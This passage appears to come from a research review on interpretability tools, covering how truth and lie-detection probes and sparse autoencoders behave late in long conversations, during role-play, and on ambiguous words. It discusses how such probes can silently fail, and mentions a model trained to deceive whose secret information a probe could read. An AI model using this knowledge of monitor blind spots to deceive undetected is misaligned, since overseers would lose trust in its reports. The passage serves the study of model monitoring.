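These results make it less likely that the model's assessment of the facts changed in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, but do not rule this out, because several turns of role-play may have a stronger effect than a single prompt. A direct test would apply von Klinski and colleagues' probe to the chakras questions at the end of the chakras conversation. If the probe still ranked the true answers higher, the model would still distinguish them from the false ones. If it failed, researchers could train a new probe at that point in the conversation, using truth labels for some topics, and test it on others. They could also question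 the model's claims, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, and check whether the model uses those claims to solve unrelated problems.

#### Evidence for a change of direction

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides a clearer case of a probe that needs a new direction. It studied a different property, whether a question contains enough information to answer, and reports that probes fitted on single questions were at or below chance in longer conversations for three of four models. These probes typically classified the question as answerable one or two turns before the user had supplied enough information. Probes fitted on the conversations had AUROCs of about 0.93, and their directions were 57 to 81 degrees away from those of the single-question probes.

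The same information may therefore lie in a different direction once it has built up over several turns. But the users' wording alone also partly predicted the right label, so the new probes may have learned features of the conversations instead. A difference between two fitted directions can also come from the fitting, not only from the model. Jayabahu reports that on one version of a prompt, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 and a probe carried over from another version scored 0.986, although both had been perfect on conversations with allies.

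### Sparse autoencoders and the senses of a word

A sparse autoencoder might suit ambiguous words because it could have one feature for "post" as a job and another for "post" as mail. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 Small, using 1,112 pairs of contexts that contained the same word. The word had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. The test compared the most active feature in the two contexts of each pair. Ideally, it would be the same when the meanings matched and different when they did not.

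Some features fitted this description well. After a sentence about astronauts, the most active feature for "space" favoured words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". After one about the space between someone's teeth, it favoured "layout", "occupied" and "vacated". Other cases were less clear, such as "ball" in the sense of a dance, where the feature mostly favoured word fragments such as "oons", which turns "ball" into "balloons". Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

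The study also found that the features for two different senses were further apart than the model's original vectors. It didn't compare pairs with the same sense, so we can't tell whether the difference in meaning caused the extra distance. Sparse features could spread all uses of a word further apart, just as cosine similarity in late layers could understate the differences between senses that the output step uses.

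Their measure of specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, has a related problem. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward. But an autoencoder that activated features at random would also score very highly, because two uses of a word would rarely get the same top feature, and it would fail on same-meaning pairs for the same reason. Features taken from the output of attention had the highest specificity but did worse on a measure that also counts same-meaning pairs. This could mean that attention separates senses, as Minegishi and colleagues conclude, or that its features vary more whether or not the meaning changes.

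Larger feature lists generally improved accuracy, up to about 64 times as many features as the original vector had numbers. Newer designs that compress the vectors more efficiently did not separate meanings better than the basic one. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's vectors well and still separate word senses poorly. The test used short contexts, so it doesn't show whether a feature that stands for jobs early in a conversation still does so later.

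### Why earlier text matters to these tools

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders do not account for how a model's representations change through a text. Training penalizes an autoencoder for reproducing a vector inaccurately and for using many features. These penalties are computed separately for each token, then added up. Mathematically, this amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout the text.

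Language models fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that vectors varied in more independent ways later in a text, as one would expect if they accumulated information. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in a token's vector. If a late vector needs more features than the autoencoder allows, the autoencoder may assign different features to two nearly identical vectors. A researcher could then mistake a small change in the model for a sudden one.

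Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that earlier vectors predict and a part that is new:

h ≈ predictable part + new part

The method uses attention over the earlier text to compute the predictable part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. It reproduced the vectors about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders. In stories, the predictable part was more similar within an event than between events, while ordinary features mostly grouped identical words. On the task with words on a grid, the predictable part showed the grid's layout most clearly.

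In chats, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. This could be useful for conversations where the model changes roles. But the researchers used only the first 350 tokens of each chat, which usually covered a single turn, so they did not test the kind of change that Lampinen and colleagues found.

The two studies also identify different problems. Lubana and colleagues show that features depend on earlier text, which could be true even if every feature kept its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues show that a label that fits a direction in one context can be wrong in another. A method that accounts for earlier text might solve only the first problem. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, assumes that a text's high-level properties are similar at any two points in it, but in the debate about consciousness, the speaker's position was a high-level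 property that changed with every message.

### Using a probe late in a conversation

Suppose a company fits a lie-detection probe on short questions, finds that it is 99% accurate, and runs it on the fortieth turn of a conversation. The 99% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the probe will work there. Checking it with a few generic questions late in the conversation could give false reassurance. In both of Lampinen and colleagues' main conversations, their probe still worked on generic questions when its classifications had reversed on questions about the topic under discussion.

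A better check would use questions with known answers, on the same topic and equally far into the conversation. It would also include conversations in which the model plays a role, maintains a mistake or follows an instruction to answer falsely, because these separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. Even a varied set of tests can miss a weakness. On Gemma 4 31B, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confusing truth with such properties, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description.

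The company should also compare the conversation with an equally long one on an unrelated topic. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant text can noticeably shift a sentence's representation along the directions that probes use. Without this comparison, the company could mistake an effect of added text for an effect of the role.

The length of a text alone does not necessarily make a probe fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but a redesigned probe trained only on short texts did almost as well, with an error rate of 2.53% compared with 2.38%. This is encouraging for searching long documents, but it does not show that a probe will still work when the model's role changes.

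If a probe fails late in a conversation, researchers should fit a new one at that point and report both results. If the new probe succeeds, that would show that the information is still available, but not that the model uses it. In Jayabahu's experiment, the secret bit could be read perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers in the model trained to deceive. Researchers who want to steer a model therefore need to test separately how steering affects its answers at each stage of the conversation where they plan to intervene.

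The same applies to the direction from mail to jobs. Before using it to interpret an ambiguous "post" late in a chat, researchers should insert unambiguous uses of the word at that point, half about jobs and half about mail, and check that the direction still separates the two meanings.
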